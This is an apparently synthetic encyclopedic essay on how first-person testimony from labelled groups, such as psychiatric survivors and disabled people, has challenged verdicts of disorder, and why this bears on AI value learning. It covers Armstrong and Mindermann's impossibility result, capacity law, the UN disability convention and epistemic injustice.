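# First-person testimony and advocacy in overturning verdicts of disorder and irrationality

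## Verdicts of disorder or irrationality, and why value learning relies on them

Doctors, courts and researchers sometimes judge that a person's trait, desire or choice comes from disorder or irrationality, and so does not express what the person values. A pathology verdict is a judgment of this kind that carries authority. A psychiatric diagnosis can be one, and so can a tribunal's finding that a patient lacks the capacity to refuse a drug. The people a verdict applies to are a labelled group, and what they say about their own experience, reasons and wellbeing is first-person testimony. Several labelled groups have disputed the verdicts on them, and some of those verdicts have since been withdrawn or changed. How much the testimony should count is an old question in psychiatry and law. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because engineers who want a machine to learn what people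 value must somehow tell it which behaviour to treat as a mistake.

### What a verdict does

People must ordinarily respect a refusal, but they can override it once they class it as a symptom. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that everyone has capacity, and an unwise decision does not by itself rebut that presumption. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate a choice. Other people then decide in the person's "best interests". They must consider the person's wishes, feelings and values, but they no longer need the person's agreement. A carer who has taken reasonable steps to check capacity, and who reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the act is in their best interests, has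 the same legal protection as if the person had consented.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "weigh". A patient who gives enormous weight to a side effect may be weighing it badly, or may care about it a great deal.

A change in a verdict, here called a reversal, can take several forms. The authority may remove the label, as the American Psychiatric Association (APA) did in 1973 when it voted to drop homosexuality from its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). It may keep the label and rewrite the criteria, as the APA did for autism in the manual's fifth edition in 2013. Or it may agree that people are ill but change its account of the cause. Many doctors held that patients with chronic fatigue syndrome stayed unwell because of mistaken beliefs about their illness, but in 2015 the US Institute of Medicine described the condition as a serious systemic disease.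 An authority that removes a label concedes that there was no disorder to treat, while one that changes the cause still considers the patient ill and withdraws only the claim of faulty thinking.

### The value learner's problem

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from what they do and say. The best-studied technique is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation. The inverse method infers the reward function from the behaviour. Most versions assume that people choose well, with at most random slips. But people also make systematic errors, so the learner has to infer both what a person wants and how the person's reasoning falls short of getting it.

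Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot settle both. Their set-up has a set of situations and a set of actions. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy π states which action the person takes in each situation. Between the two stands a planner p, which takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, and which contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A person is then a pair (p, R), and observation imposes a single constraint on the pair:

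p(R) = π

The set-up makes the learner's task easier by giving it all of π, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation and further observation would add nothing.

Even so, every reward function fits the person's policy π, because a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives gives p(R) = π for any R. Regret measures the practical harm as the gap between the best achievable score on the true reward function and the score the machine's policy achieves. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the machine adopts, its regret is at least half of the worst possible on some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out.

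Consider one situation, a doctor's offer of medication, and two actions, accepting and refusing. The person refuses.

| What the person values | R(accept) | R(refuse) | How the person chooses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being untreated | −1 | 1 | Takes the higher-scoring action | Refuses |
| Treatment | 1 | −1 | Takes the lower-scoring action | Refuses |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the scores | Refuses |

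A person might refuse treatment because they reason well and value being untreated, or because they reason badly and value treatment. A machine that adopted the first explanation would help them avoid treatment, while one that adopted the second would arrange it over their protests. The bad reasoner in the table is a caricature, since few people reliably pick what they like least. A more realistic example is a patient who wants to be well but does not believe they are ill, and so expects nothing from the drug.

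In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada had to choose between readings much like these. Scott Starson had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals since 1985, mostly with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and was detained after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. He refused the proposed medication. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board found him incapable of deciding, partly because it thought his denial of his disorder "almost total". Six of the nine judges sided with Starson. As they read the record, he admitted to symptoms that others would call manic and rejected only the word "illness". He objected to the drugs' very purpose, which was to slow his thinking, because every drug he had tried had interfered with his work in physics, which he valued above all else. The three dissenters found ample support for the Board in the same record. On their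 account, his delusional state kept him from seeing his difficulties as a problem that treatment might address. In 2005 his psychiatrist, who feared that Starson might die, again judged him incapable, and the Board again agreed.

A sensible way to test such a case is to ask whether the man would take a drug that left his thinking alone. If he prizes a quick mind, he should say yes, and if he is in denial, he should say no. Most people would trust this test because they already assume that a person's choices mostly track what the person wants. Without that assumption, his answer can't settle the case, because a planner can always be found that errs in the new situation as well.

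### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure of simplicity they know. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Some absurd pairs are very short. One combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that simply follows π. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. Each needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so these pairs are close to the shortest possible. A learner that settled on the second would conclude that the person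 is perfectly rational and wants to make every mistake they make. Economists who estimate preferences from choices know of a similar solution. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that using the logarithm of each choice's probability as its reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the reward is still wrong.

The more troubling result concerns opposites. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

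−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Adding two minus signs to a program that models a person can turn it into one on which the person wants the exact reverse and systematically fails to get it. The change barely lengthens the program, so simplicity gives no useful grounds for choosing between the two accounts.

The weakest part of the argument is that simplicity favours the absurd pairs only if the sensible pair is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. Their reasons are plausible. A sensible account would have to state, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways the price that someone will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Still, the shortest program for a person's behaviour, however long, might use that person's real wants and reasoning, and then the absurd pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. This objection does little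 against the reversed pair, which would be at most a few symbols longer.

Later work has mostly taken the impossibility as given. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) observe that a method must either assume how people turn wants into behaviour or learn it from cases where the wants are known. Assuming it is risky, and they cite a proof that, in some settings, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Their system learns from known cases and comes close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. This works well with a robot arm because the experimenter sets the goal and can label each example, but when a patient refuses a drug, somebody has to supply the label, which is exactly what doctor and patient dispute. Agents that are still learning to act well pose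 a similar difficulty. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), without stronger assumptions about their rationality, their behaviour reveals the action they prefer in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others.

### Shared judgments as the missing assumption

The learner lacks a normative assumption, which the essay *Normative assumptions* defines as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) that lead to the same policy. No observation could distinguish them, so the assumption is part of the definition of the person's reward, not a means of discovering it. One example is "People get what they want more often than they get its opposite", which would rule out the reversed pair.

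A pathology verdict has the same form. Saying that a refusal comes from illness assigns it to p, while saying that the patient means it assigns it to R. The 1973 decision moved same-sex desire from p to R. The change over chronic fatigue instead corrected the assumptions about the world that had made patients look irrational, since avoiding exertion is good planning if exertion makes someone worse.

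Armstrong and Mindermann suggest where usable assumptions might come from. People call each other irrational all the time, and they often agree. Since the impossibility result binds human observers as much as machines, people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and a machine might borrow them. Almost everybody counts it as a bias when an irrelevant number changes what a shopper will pay, and almost nobody defends it as a value. The essay *Is my result wrong* traces the agreement to evolved "empathy modules", which differ little from one person to the next. If H and J are observers, K is the person they observe, and E stands for each one's estimate of what K wants, then:

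E_H ≈ E_J ≈ E_K

The last term is K's own estimate, which draws on inside knowledge of K's deliberations.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, sketches how engineers could use this. They would label a few agreed examples of bias and of preference, and hope that these unlock everything else that people have written about wants and errors. Without the labels, more text is of little use. The learner can treat any sentence as one more action to explain, much as a listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. "I do not want this drug" is then a sound that the patient makes in certain situations. First-person testimony thus offers no way round the impossibility result, because it tells the learner about values only if the learner already assumes something about when people describe themselves correctly. (Armstrong has explored one such assumption, that expressions of regret reveal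 what a person wanted.)

### When the shared judgment is wrong

The reversals are a problem for this proposal, which treats agreement among observers as the mark of a sound assumption. A value learner that took its labels from American psychiatry's official manual before 1973 would have learned to count same-sex desire as a malfunction of the planner. Checking whether the professional observers agreed with one another might well not have revealed the error. The dissent came from the people observed. Gay activists had contested the diagnosis for years, just as many patients with chronic fatigue syndrome rejected the psychological account of their illness. In the notation above, E_H ≈ E_J can hold while E_K differs from both.

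There is reason to expect this failure when people judge a group labelled disordered or irrational, because the group often lives in a way that its judges have never tried. *Is my result wrong* concedes that empathy modules work well only in typical situations and vary somewhat between cultures. Agreement among the judges may also be weaker evidence than it looks. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people absorb from their society. If that is even partly right, a thousand observers who absorbed the same norm provide much less evidence than a thousand independent witnesses would.

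Relying on E_K alone would not easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In one experiment they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other one. People also object to verdicts that nobody has since found reason to reverse.

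A designer also cannot leave the matter open, because the normative assumption determines what the machine does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. Starson could challenge the Board's verdict before a judge, and he won in three courts. A normative assumption in a value learner would apply to everyone the system serves, and most of them would never know it was there.

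So the designer needs a rule for cases where observers agree that a choice is an error but the person who made it says, on reflection, that they stand by it. One view gives the people judged the final say. Another treats their testimony as evidence that experts lack and must test, and a third would discount it or confine it to a narrow range of questions. These views differ on how much a person's own account should count in deciding whether a choice belongs to p or to R, when that person's reliability is itself in doubt.

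## The view that the people judged should have the final say

Two political movements did most to develop the view that a person's own word should decide whether their choice stands. Former psychiatric patients began to organise around 1970, and physically disabled people in Britain set up their own organisation soon afterwards. Members of both movements wanted control over their own lives, and they argued for it in speeches, newsletters and pamphlets, and later in the negotiations over a United Nations treaty.

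### The psychiatric survivor movement

Individual patients protested about a century before lasting groups formed. Elizabeth Packard, whose husband had committed her to an Illinois asylum, published the first of several books and pamphlets about it in 1868, as Judi Chamberlin recounts in *The Ex-Patients' Movement* (1990). *Activist Sources and the Survivor Movement* (Blayney, 2022) lists five groups that formed in North America between 1970 and 1972, including the Insane Liberation Front in Portland, Oregon, and the Mental Patients' Liberation Front in Boston. In March 1973 patients and a few social workers started the Mental Patients Union at a London day hospital.

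Chamberlin, a former patient, belonged to the Boston group. Her book *On Our Own* (1978) describes the early groups and argues for services that patients run themselves, like the drop-in centre and residences that a Vancouver group opened in 1971.

Many American groups came to exclude professionals. Chamberlin gives a practical reason, which is that the few non-patients in mixed groups tended to end up leading them. She also thought that patients needed to talk among themselves. By comparing their life stories, members came to believe that problems their doctors had called internal followed a pattern of mistreatment. Chamberlin does not suppose that patients understand their situation from the start. Ex-patients, she writes, had absorbed the same stereotypes of incompetence as everyone else. The testimony she trusts is therefore close to endorsement, a person's statement on reflection that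 they stand by a choice or trait. (A sceptic would reply that a group can also talk its members into a mistake.)

In the mid-1980s the American movement split. A branch of the National Institute of Mental Health began paying for conferences of "consumers", patients who wanted better services and a say in running them. Those who wanted to end forced treatment founded what became the National Association of Psychiatric Survivors. Chamberlin sided with them, arguing that "consumer" implies a power that nobody subject to compulsory treatment has. According to Zucker (2014), in *Voices of Experience*, consumers tend to accept that they have a psychiatric disability, while survivors question whether mental illness exists as a distinct thing and see distress as a response to unbearable circumstances. The labels fit Britain less well. Blayney finds that "survivor" became common there in the 1980s,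 when many groups were starting to work with professionals and charities.

The Hearing Voices groups apply the movement's principle to a single experience. They began in the Netherlands in the late 1980s, when a patient, Patsy Hage, persuaded her psychiatrist, Marius Romme, to take an interest in what her voices meant to her. Members compare ways of living with their voices, and each may explain them as illness, the result of trauma, spirits or something else. Nobody has to accept a diagnosis to attend.

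### The disability-rights movement and the social model

In 1972 Paul Hunt wrote to *The Guardian* calling for a new organisation controlled by disabled people. Baldwinson's *UPIAS Research Notes* (2019) traces the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) to that letter. In November 1975 UPIAS met the Disability Alliance, a federation campaigning for a state income for disabled people. The two published a record of the meeting, with commentaries, as *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976).

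The booklet distinguishes impairment from disability, which people usually treat as the same thing. An impairment is a missing or defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body. Disability is the disadvantage that follows when a society takes little or no account of people with impairments and so excludes them. If a woman who cannot walk misses out on a job because the office can only be reached by steps, her inability to walk is an impairment, while the steps and the lost job are part of her disability. UPIAS pointed out that people with mildly impaired eyesight are probably no poorer than anyone else, because society excludes hardly anybody for wearing glasses. This account became known as the social model.

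UPIAS disagreed with the Alliance partly over expertise. Some thirty experts had worked out the Alliance's proposals before it had a constitution or had ensured that disabled people took part. UPIAS replied that such experts had never concerned themselves with the real cause of disability, and that disabled people had to "become their own experts". It still accepted that disabled people would take control of their lives with the advice and help of others.

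Campaigners for independent living put this view into practice. They hold that anyone, however severe the impairment, can live independently with the right equipment, assistants and transport, and that the disabled person should choose the mix. By the 1990s many in the wider disability movement had adopted the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Following the slogan would not necessarily give disabled people the final say, since a government can consult them and then overrule them.

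An argument about wheelchairs may not carry over to psychiatry. UPIAS wrote only about physical impairment and took the impairment itself as given. A wheelchair user can tell whether she wants a ramp, but a psychiatric verdict often casts doubt on the judgement that the person would use to contest it.

### The arguments

Observers can see that a patient is slow or agitated, but only the patient knows what the voices, the drug or the locked ward are like. If judging what is good for someone requires that knowledge, the patient is the best judge. Chamberlin made the point in a speech published as *Citizenship Rights and Psychiatric Disability* (1998): "Our expertise comes from our lives." She added that a diagnosis strips behaviour of the context that gives it meaning. But what is good for a patient also depends on what would happen with and without treatment, and experience is a less certain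 guide to that. Scott Starson, the patient in the Canadian case, knew better than any doctor what the drugs did to his work in physics, but he had no such advantage in predicting how he would fare if he kept refusing them.

It is also the patient, rather than the doctor, who bears the consequences of treatment. Someone who takes an antipsychotic for years may develop tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. Ferreira (2026), who was involuntarily admitted several times, writes in *Held but not healed* that coercion teaches people to hide their distress because honesty invites punishment. If a decision belongs to whoever bears its consequences, this one belongs to the patient, though families and sometimes strangers bear them too. Chamberlin answers that the state may not imprison people merely because someone expects them to commit a crime, and that it should treat people with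 a psychiatric label the same way. This argument addresses danger to others better than danger to the patient, who may wish ten years later that someone had stepped in.

Critics of the professions also argue that professionals have a stake in the answer and a record of getting it wrong. In *Disability Challenge* (1981), UPIAS accused the Alliance of doing little more than promoting the interests of its "expert" leadership. Ferreira blames short-staffed services and fear of liability for making quick control pass for good care. Doctors lobotomised thousands of patients, and American psychiatry listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. These are good reasons to trust professionals less, but they do not show that patients judge any better. They might equally support giving the decision to an independent court, which American patients partly won in the 1980s. Chamberlin reports that most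 patients who refused drugs and got a hearing still had to take them. The outcomes alone do not show whether judges were deferring to psychiatrists or whether most of the refusals were ones that any careful judge would override.

Chamberlin's main argument needs no claim about who judges better:

1. Adults may make choices that are irrational or bad for them, provided they break no law.
2. A psychiatric label is not a good enough reason to take that freedom away.
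3. So adults with a psychiatric label may make irrational or bad choices too.

She argued that "if you are considered normal, you have the right to be wrong." People overeat, drive too fast and skydive, and a cancer patient may go to a faith healer. She would extend the same freedom to anyone who can express a wish, however irrational it seems, excluding only people who are comatose or otherwise unable to communicate.

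Her opponents mostly reject the second premise. They say that an inability to make the decision justifies the override, whatever the person's label. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* takes this approach and also applies to cancer patients, so her faith healer example is weaker than it looks. Chamberlin replies that competence "lies very much in the eye of the beholder". Her complaint is strongest against laws that allow an override regardless of competence. Under England's Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can give a detained patient psychiatric drugs even if the patient has capacity and refuses, but they could not override a competent cancer patient's refusal of cancer treatment.

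### Who decides and who is right

The movements make two claims that are easy to confuse: that the person should decide (authority) and that the person is right (accuracy). The argument from access to experience supports authority only by supporting accuracy, whereas the argument from the right to be wrong supports authority without supporting accuracy. Chamberlin kept the two claims separate when she wrote that whether mental illness has a genetic or biochemical cause is "irrelevant", because even a real disease would not give psychiatrists the power to lock people up.

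She also made claims of the other sort, such as her prediction that nobody would ever find a gene for schizophrenia. Geneticists have since linked more than two hundred regions of the genome to the condition, each with a small effect. She was right that there is no single gene, but her wider suggestion that such a search was futile has not held up. This doesn't weaken her case against forced treatment, because that case never depended on the prediction.

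The distinction also helps with disagreement among patients. Chamberlin concedes that some patient groups promote the illness account, and that by far the largest number of patients and ex-patients identify with none of the organisations. This disagreement is a serious problem if testimony is to settle what is true, but much less of one if each person decides only about their own treatment. However, that authority covers only the person's own life. A man's right to refuse lithium does not give him a say over whether bipolar disorder belongs in the DSM, so the right to be wrong does not by itself support overturning any verdict.

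Anyone who holds this view should also accept testimony that favours coercion. Ferreira acknowledges that some people say coercion helped them, but discounts their accounts because they date from before the UN disability treaty of 2006, when the law did not fully recognise patients' autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her case, because it gives less weight to what people say about their own lives on the basis of the conditions they lived under. Sceptics do the same when they dismiss a preference as an adjustment to limited options.

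If the people judged have the final say, a value learner may not impose its answer on someone who objects. This rule does not determine whether a refusal belongs to the planner p or to the reward function R, and a machine could obey it while believing the person mistaken. To know what to suggest or explain, the machine would still need to judge whether the person is right.

### "Will and preferences" in the UN disability convention

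The UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted the article in *General comment No. 1* in 2014. This interpretation comes close to making Chamberlin's right to be wrong part of international law.

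The Committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. States usually make legal capacity depend on mental capacity, but on the Committee's reading they may not, even when the lack of skill is "actual" and not merely "perceived".

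The Committee describes three grounds on which states take away legal capacity: a diagnosis, a decision that seems harmful, or an inability to understand and weigh the relevant information. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* uses the third, which the Committee rejects for two reasons. The first is that authorities apply such tests in a discriminatory way. The Act is open to that charge, since only people with a mental impairment can fail its test. The second is that assessors presume to assess the inner workings of another mind. This objection may be too broad, because working out what another person wants requires something similar.

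The Committee wants to replace guardians with supporters. This applies the idea of independent living to decisions, with a trusted friend in the role of the personal assistant. A disabled person might choose a friend to explain a contract, or write down in advance what should happen in a crisis. The person may dismiss a supporter at any time, and safeguards against manipulation must still respect the right to "take risks and make mistakes".

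When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after real effort, the Committee requires decision-makers to rely on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has pneumonia and can no longer communicate. Under a best-interests standard, her past wishes are only one consideration. Under the Committee's standard, her doctors ask what she would choose, judging by what she has said and how she has lived, and if they conclude that she would refuse antibiotics, they don't give her any.

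Cases are harder when a person's wishes conflict. A man with bipolar disorder might write an advance directive while well, asking for hospital treatment if he becomes manic, and then refuse treatment during an episode. The Committee says that he should decide for himself when the directive takes effect, and that an assessment that he lacks mental capacity should not trigger it. It also says that others must respect his decisions at all times, including in a crisis. It doesn't explain which of his two decisions prevails, so someone else has to choose between them.

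In 2018 the Committee made its position stricter by correcting one word of *General comment No. 1*. The 2014 text had defined substitute decision-making, which states must abolish, by three features: the system removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. The correction changed "and" to "or", so any one of these features is now enough. The original definition might not have covered a court-appointed guardian who faithfully did whatever the person wanted, but the corrected one would.

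### How states and psychiatrists have answered

Some states anticipated the problem. When Canada ratified the treaty in 2010, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making and reserved the right to continue it. A few states have moved much closer to the Committee's position. Peru abolished most guardianship of disabled adults in 2018, and Colombia did the same in 2019. Most countries have kept both guardianship and compulsory treatment, and the Committee continues to object. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the Committee's advice to North Korea that year to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making".

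Many psychiatrists think the Committee's reading would harm the people it is meant to protect. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that it threatened patients' rights to health, liberty and even life. For example, a woman who stops eating because she believes her food is poisoned may die while her supporters respect her will, although a few weeks of treatment might have returned her to a state in which she wanted to live. The Committee's answer is more and better support. It also says evidence shows that forced treatment is ineffective, but cites no study in that passage. Whatever the evidence shows, the woman's case is difficult for the Committee's position, because she wants to avoid poison, not to starve, and feeding her would arguably serve her will.

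Europe has not settled the matter. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the lawful detention of "persons of unsound mind", almost exactly the label that the UN Committee calls discriminatory. Yet every member of the Council of Europe, the human-rights body behind that convention, has also ratified the UN treaty. From 2012 the Council worked on a protocol to regulate involuntary psychiatric treatment and set common safeguards for it. Campaigners opposed it, arguing that regulating a practice also legitimises it. Mental Health Europe (2026) warned that the protocol would probably increase forced treatment.

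On 28 January 2026 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously rejected the text in its opinion on the *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*. Some groups called the vote a landmark. Heuwing (2026), in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, considers that premature because the vote leaves the conflict between abolishing coercion and regulating it unresolved. The opinion supports Heuwing's view, since the same paragraph recognises a need for "exceptional, last-resort measures" and asks for any new instrument to align fully with the UN Committee's general comments, which permit no such measures. The opinion does not bind the Committee of Ministers, which will decide what happens to the draft.

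### What the movements changed

The movements' clearest gains were in law and services. Seven patients at Boston State Hospital sued in 1975, and their case established a limited right in Massachusetts to refuse psychiatric drugs. Courts in New York and California later recognised similar rights. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers psychiatric disabilities, although ex-patients joined the campaign for it late. *Subjectivity, Citizenship and Mental Health* (2021), a chapter by two survivor-researchers, reports that service users in Britain set up their own crisis and advice services, gained a required role in training social workers, and helped create a research unit at London's Institute of Psychiatry.

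Some of these successes changed as the health system took them over. Peter Beresford, in *Including Our Self In Struggle*, recalls that peer support first meant other patients on his ward telling him that if they could do it, so could he. He thinks it now increasingly means a low-paid job with little power inside the services that survivors set out to challenge. He also describes British officials using the movement's arguments for inclusion to justify closing day centres, which left some of their users alone at home.

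The verdicts have hardly changed. Schizophrenia is still in the DSM, and nearly every country still allows involuntary treatment. *Subjectivity, Citizenship and Mental Health* offers a reason why so few British service users challenged the diagnoses directly, even though many of their principles supported doing so. They feared that if they rejected the medical account of their distress, others would conclude that they were in denial about being ill.

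## The view that testimony is evidence experts lack and must test

Many philosophers of science and some psychiatrists hold that labelled people know things about their conditions that experts do not, so an inquiry that leaves them out is worse. A patient who keeps quiet for fear of seeming to be in denial, for example, deprives her doctors of whatever she knows. Proponents of this view would still test what labelled people say like any other claim, and reject it if it fails. Unlike Judi Chamberlin's right to be wrong, the view is about how to find out what is true, so it also applies to whether a condition belongs in the DSM. In the notation of value learning, the person's own estimate E_K is evidence about R, and observers may overrule that estimate once they have heard it.

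### Objectivity as a social achievement

The philosopher Helen Longino gave the most general argument for this view in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She locates objectivity in how a community handles criticism, whereas people usually think of it as a trait of careful individuals who keep their values out of their work. Researchers need background assumptions to connect data to a hypothesis, for instance that a patient whose symptom score falls is better off. When everyone in a field makes the same assumption, nobody states it, and even careful researchers rarely notice it. People who do not share the assumption are more likely to notice it, so a community becomes more objective by letting them criticise its work and by changing its conclusions when the criticism holds up.

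Psychiatric patients have long attacked the assumption that lower symptom scores mean a treatment has worked. A trial may count a drug as a success because it quiets the voices people hear, even if those people are now too sedated to work or see friends. Patients who make this criticism dispute what the researchers count as success, not the trial's data. Partly in response, researchers have studied how side effects, self-esteem and peer support affect the quality of life of people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

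Hidden assumptions are especially likely to affect diagnosis because values help determine what counts as a disorder. *Patient advocacy and DSM-5* (Stein and Phillips, 2013) compares diagnoses to weeds. Unlike a square, which is the same thing everywhere, a weed is a plant that gardeners do not want, although weeds also have typical properties, such as smothering other plants. A botanist can measure the smothering but has to ask gardeners which plants they do not want. Similarly, *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision* (Gagné-Julien and Friesen, 2026) suggests that people who hear voices could help a committee distinguish distressing voices from helpful ones.

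Most patients lack scientific training, but Longino's argument accounts for this. She distinguishes cognitive authority, how much someone knows about a field, from intellectual authority, the skill in observation and analysis that lets people comment sensibly on matters they know less about. Gamaleldin (2026), in *Permeating Boundaries of Expertise in Psychiatry*, draws on her account to argue for including patients in DSM revision. A patient may not know how to calculate the reliability of a diagnosis but may still see that a question on the form makes no sense.

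The argument applies to people other than patients, since social workers, family doctors or psychiatrists from another country might expose the same assumptions. Patients also have their own assumptions, which everyone else must be free to criticise. Aftab notes in *Can The Psychopathologized Speak?* (2022) that people disagree about how to include patients and what requirements that process may impose.

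### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory gives a reason to seek out patients in particular. It goes back to Karl Marx, who thought the class that controls production also shapes what passes for knowledge, and that workers are better placed to see this. Nancy Hartsock extended the idea to women in 1983. Later feminist philosophers, including Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie, dropped the suggestion that all women see the world alike.

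The theory holds that what people know depends partly on their social position, because it affects what they experience and which ideas they have for describing it. It also holds that people with little power have an advantage on some questions, since they experience failures that others rarely encounter and have less to gain from preserving the accepted account. A psychiatrist may never find out, for example, that patients on her ward say they no longer hear voices just to get discharged.

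This advantage is only potential. A patient who accepts everything her doctors believe about her cannot correct them. Standpoint theorists therefore also require critical reflection, in which people compare their experiences and ask how the accepted account of them came about. Suppose a woman on an antipsychotic feels flat and slow, and her doctor has told her that apathy is a symptom of her illness. Alone, she has little way of telling whether he is right. In a patients' group she meets a dozen people whose flatness began within weeks of starting the same drug. She now has some reason to suspect the drug, a possibility her doctor had not considered. This is not proof, since doctors often prescribe a drug just when an illness is getting worse, but a trial could test whether the drug is the cause.

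The requirement of reflection answers the objection that the theory implies that everyone with a diagnosis has special wisdom. But somebody has to judge who has reflected enough. Some people think hard about psychiatry and end up grateful for their diagnosis. If activists counted only the people who came to reject theirs, they would be choosing witnesses by their conclusions. A fairer test would be whether the reflection exposes real assumptions and whether the new hypotheses it produces hold up.

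A 2003 review of patients' views on electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure, does fairly well on that measure. Diana Rose, a researcher who had used psychiatric services herself, and her colleagues included patients' own accounts, which earlier reviewers had mostly left out. They found that fewer patients felt they had benefited than those reviewers had reported, and that memory loss and informed consent mattered a great deal to patients. People with bad experiences may be keener to write them up, which could account for some of the difference in reported benefit, but it would not explain why the earlier reviewers had paid so little attention to memory loss.

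Carol Gilligan's criticism of moral psychology had a more mixed outcome. Gilligan had worked as a research assistant for Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scale of moral development ranked reasoning about rules above reasoning about relationships. She argued that girls scored lower than boys for this reason. Psychologists began studying moral reasoning based on care, but later reviews found little difference between the sexes on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan had exposed a real assumption, but her factual claim mostly failed, so psychologists gained both from listening to her and from checking what she said. Standpoint theorists tend to cite cases where outsiders were right. Without a count of the cases where outsiders were wrong, these examples show that the advantage exists but not how common it is.

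### Testimonial injustice

Experts can also lose evidence by disbelieving the people in front of them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker too little credibility, a definition quoted in *Mental Health Experts as Objects of Epistemic Injustice* (Wodziński and Moskalewicz, 2023). This wrongs the speaker and also makes the hearer miss something true.

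In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) describe a case from Crichton's time as a medical student in Munich. A young man on an acute ward said he was related to the then Soviet leader. The consultant took this to be a grandiose delusion, and therefore evidence of psychosis, but it was true. Some doubt was reasonable, since few patients are related to a head of state, but the consultant was wrong to treat that doubt as a finding about the patient.

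Doctors can make the same mistake about insight, the psychiatric term for a patient's recognition of being ill. If a doctor treats agreement with the diagnosis as confirming it, and disagreement as a further symptom, lack of insight, then nothing the patient says can count against it. Crichton and his colleagues describe a similar problem. Experienced patients learn to hide psychotic symptoms because disclosing them can lead to detention, so a psychiatrist may conclude that anyone who discloses them is too ill to hide them.

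Bueter's *Epistemic Injustice and Psychiatric Classification* (2019) applies Fricker's idea to the DSM. She calls the exclusion of patients from its revision "preemptive" testimonial injustice, because the revisers presume that patients have nothing relevant to contribute and so never ask them. She thinks this presumption is wrong because values play a role in classification, and because patients' first-person knowledge can correct criteria that are inaccurate, incomplete or biased in ways professionals have missed. In other work she adds that, given the drug industry's influence on psychiatry and the past classification of homosexuality as a disorder, patients would have more reason to trust a manual that patients had helped to write.

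The charge of prejudice is the more doubtful part of her case. The revisers excluded laypeople in general, and the leaders of the DSM-5 revision wrote that they knew of no other area of medicine that had encouraged patients and families to participate so much. But the argument about lost knowledge does not depend on anyone's motives, because a committee that never asks patients misses any corrections they could make to the criteria.

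### When clinicians have reason to doubt

Some psychiatrists think that talk of epistemic injustice could damage clinical practice. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, argue that a psychiatric diagnosis is unlike race or gender, because mental illness sometimes affects how reliable a person is. They imagine a depressed, suicidal man in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and marks around his neck suggest that he has tried to hang himself. A doctor who took his word for it could put his life at risk.

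They add that psychiatrists who hear an unlikely story call relatives, look up old records and revise their opinion over several days, which should limit the harm from an initial mistake. They also complain that critics generalise from a few striking cases without showing that these are typical. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2025) makes the same complaint about the wider literature, where strong claims about the prevalence of such injustice rest on little empirical evidence.

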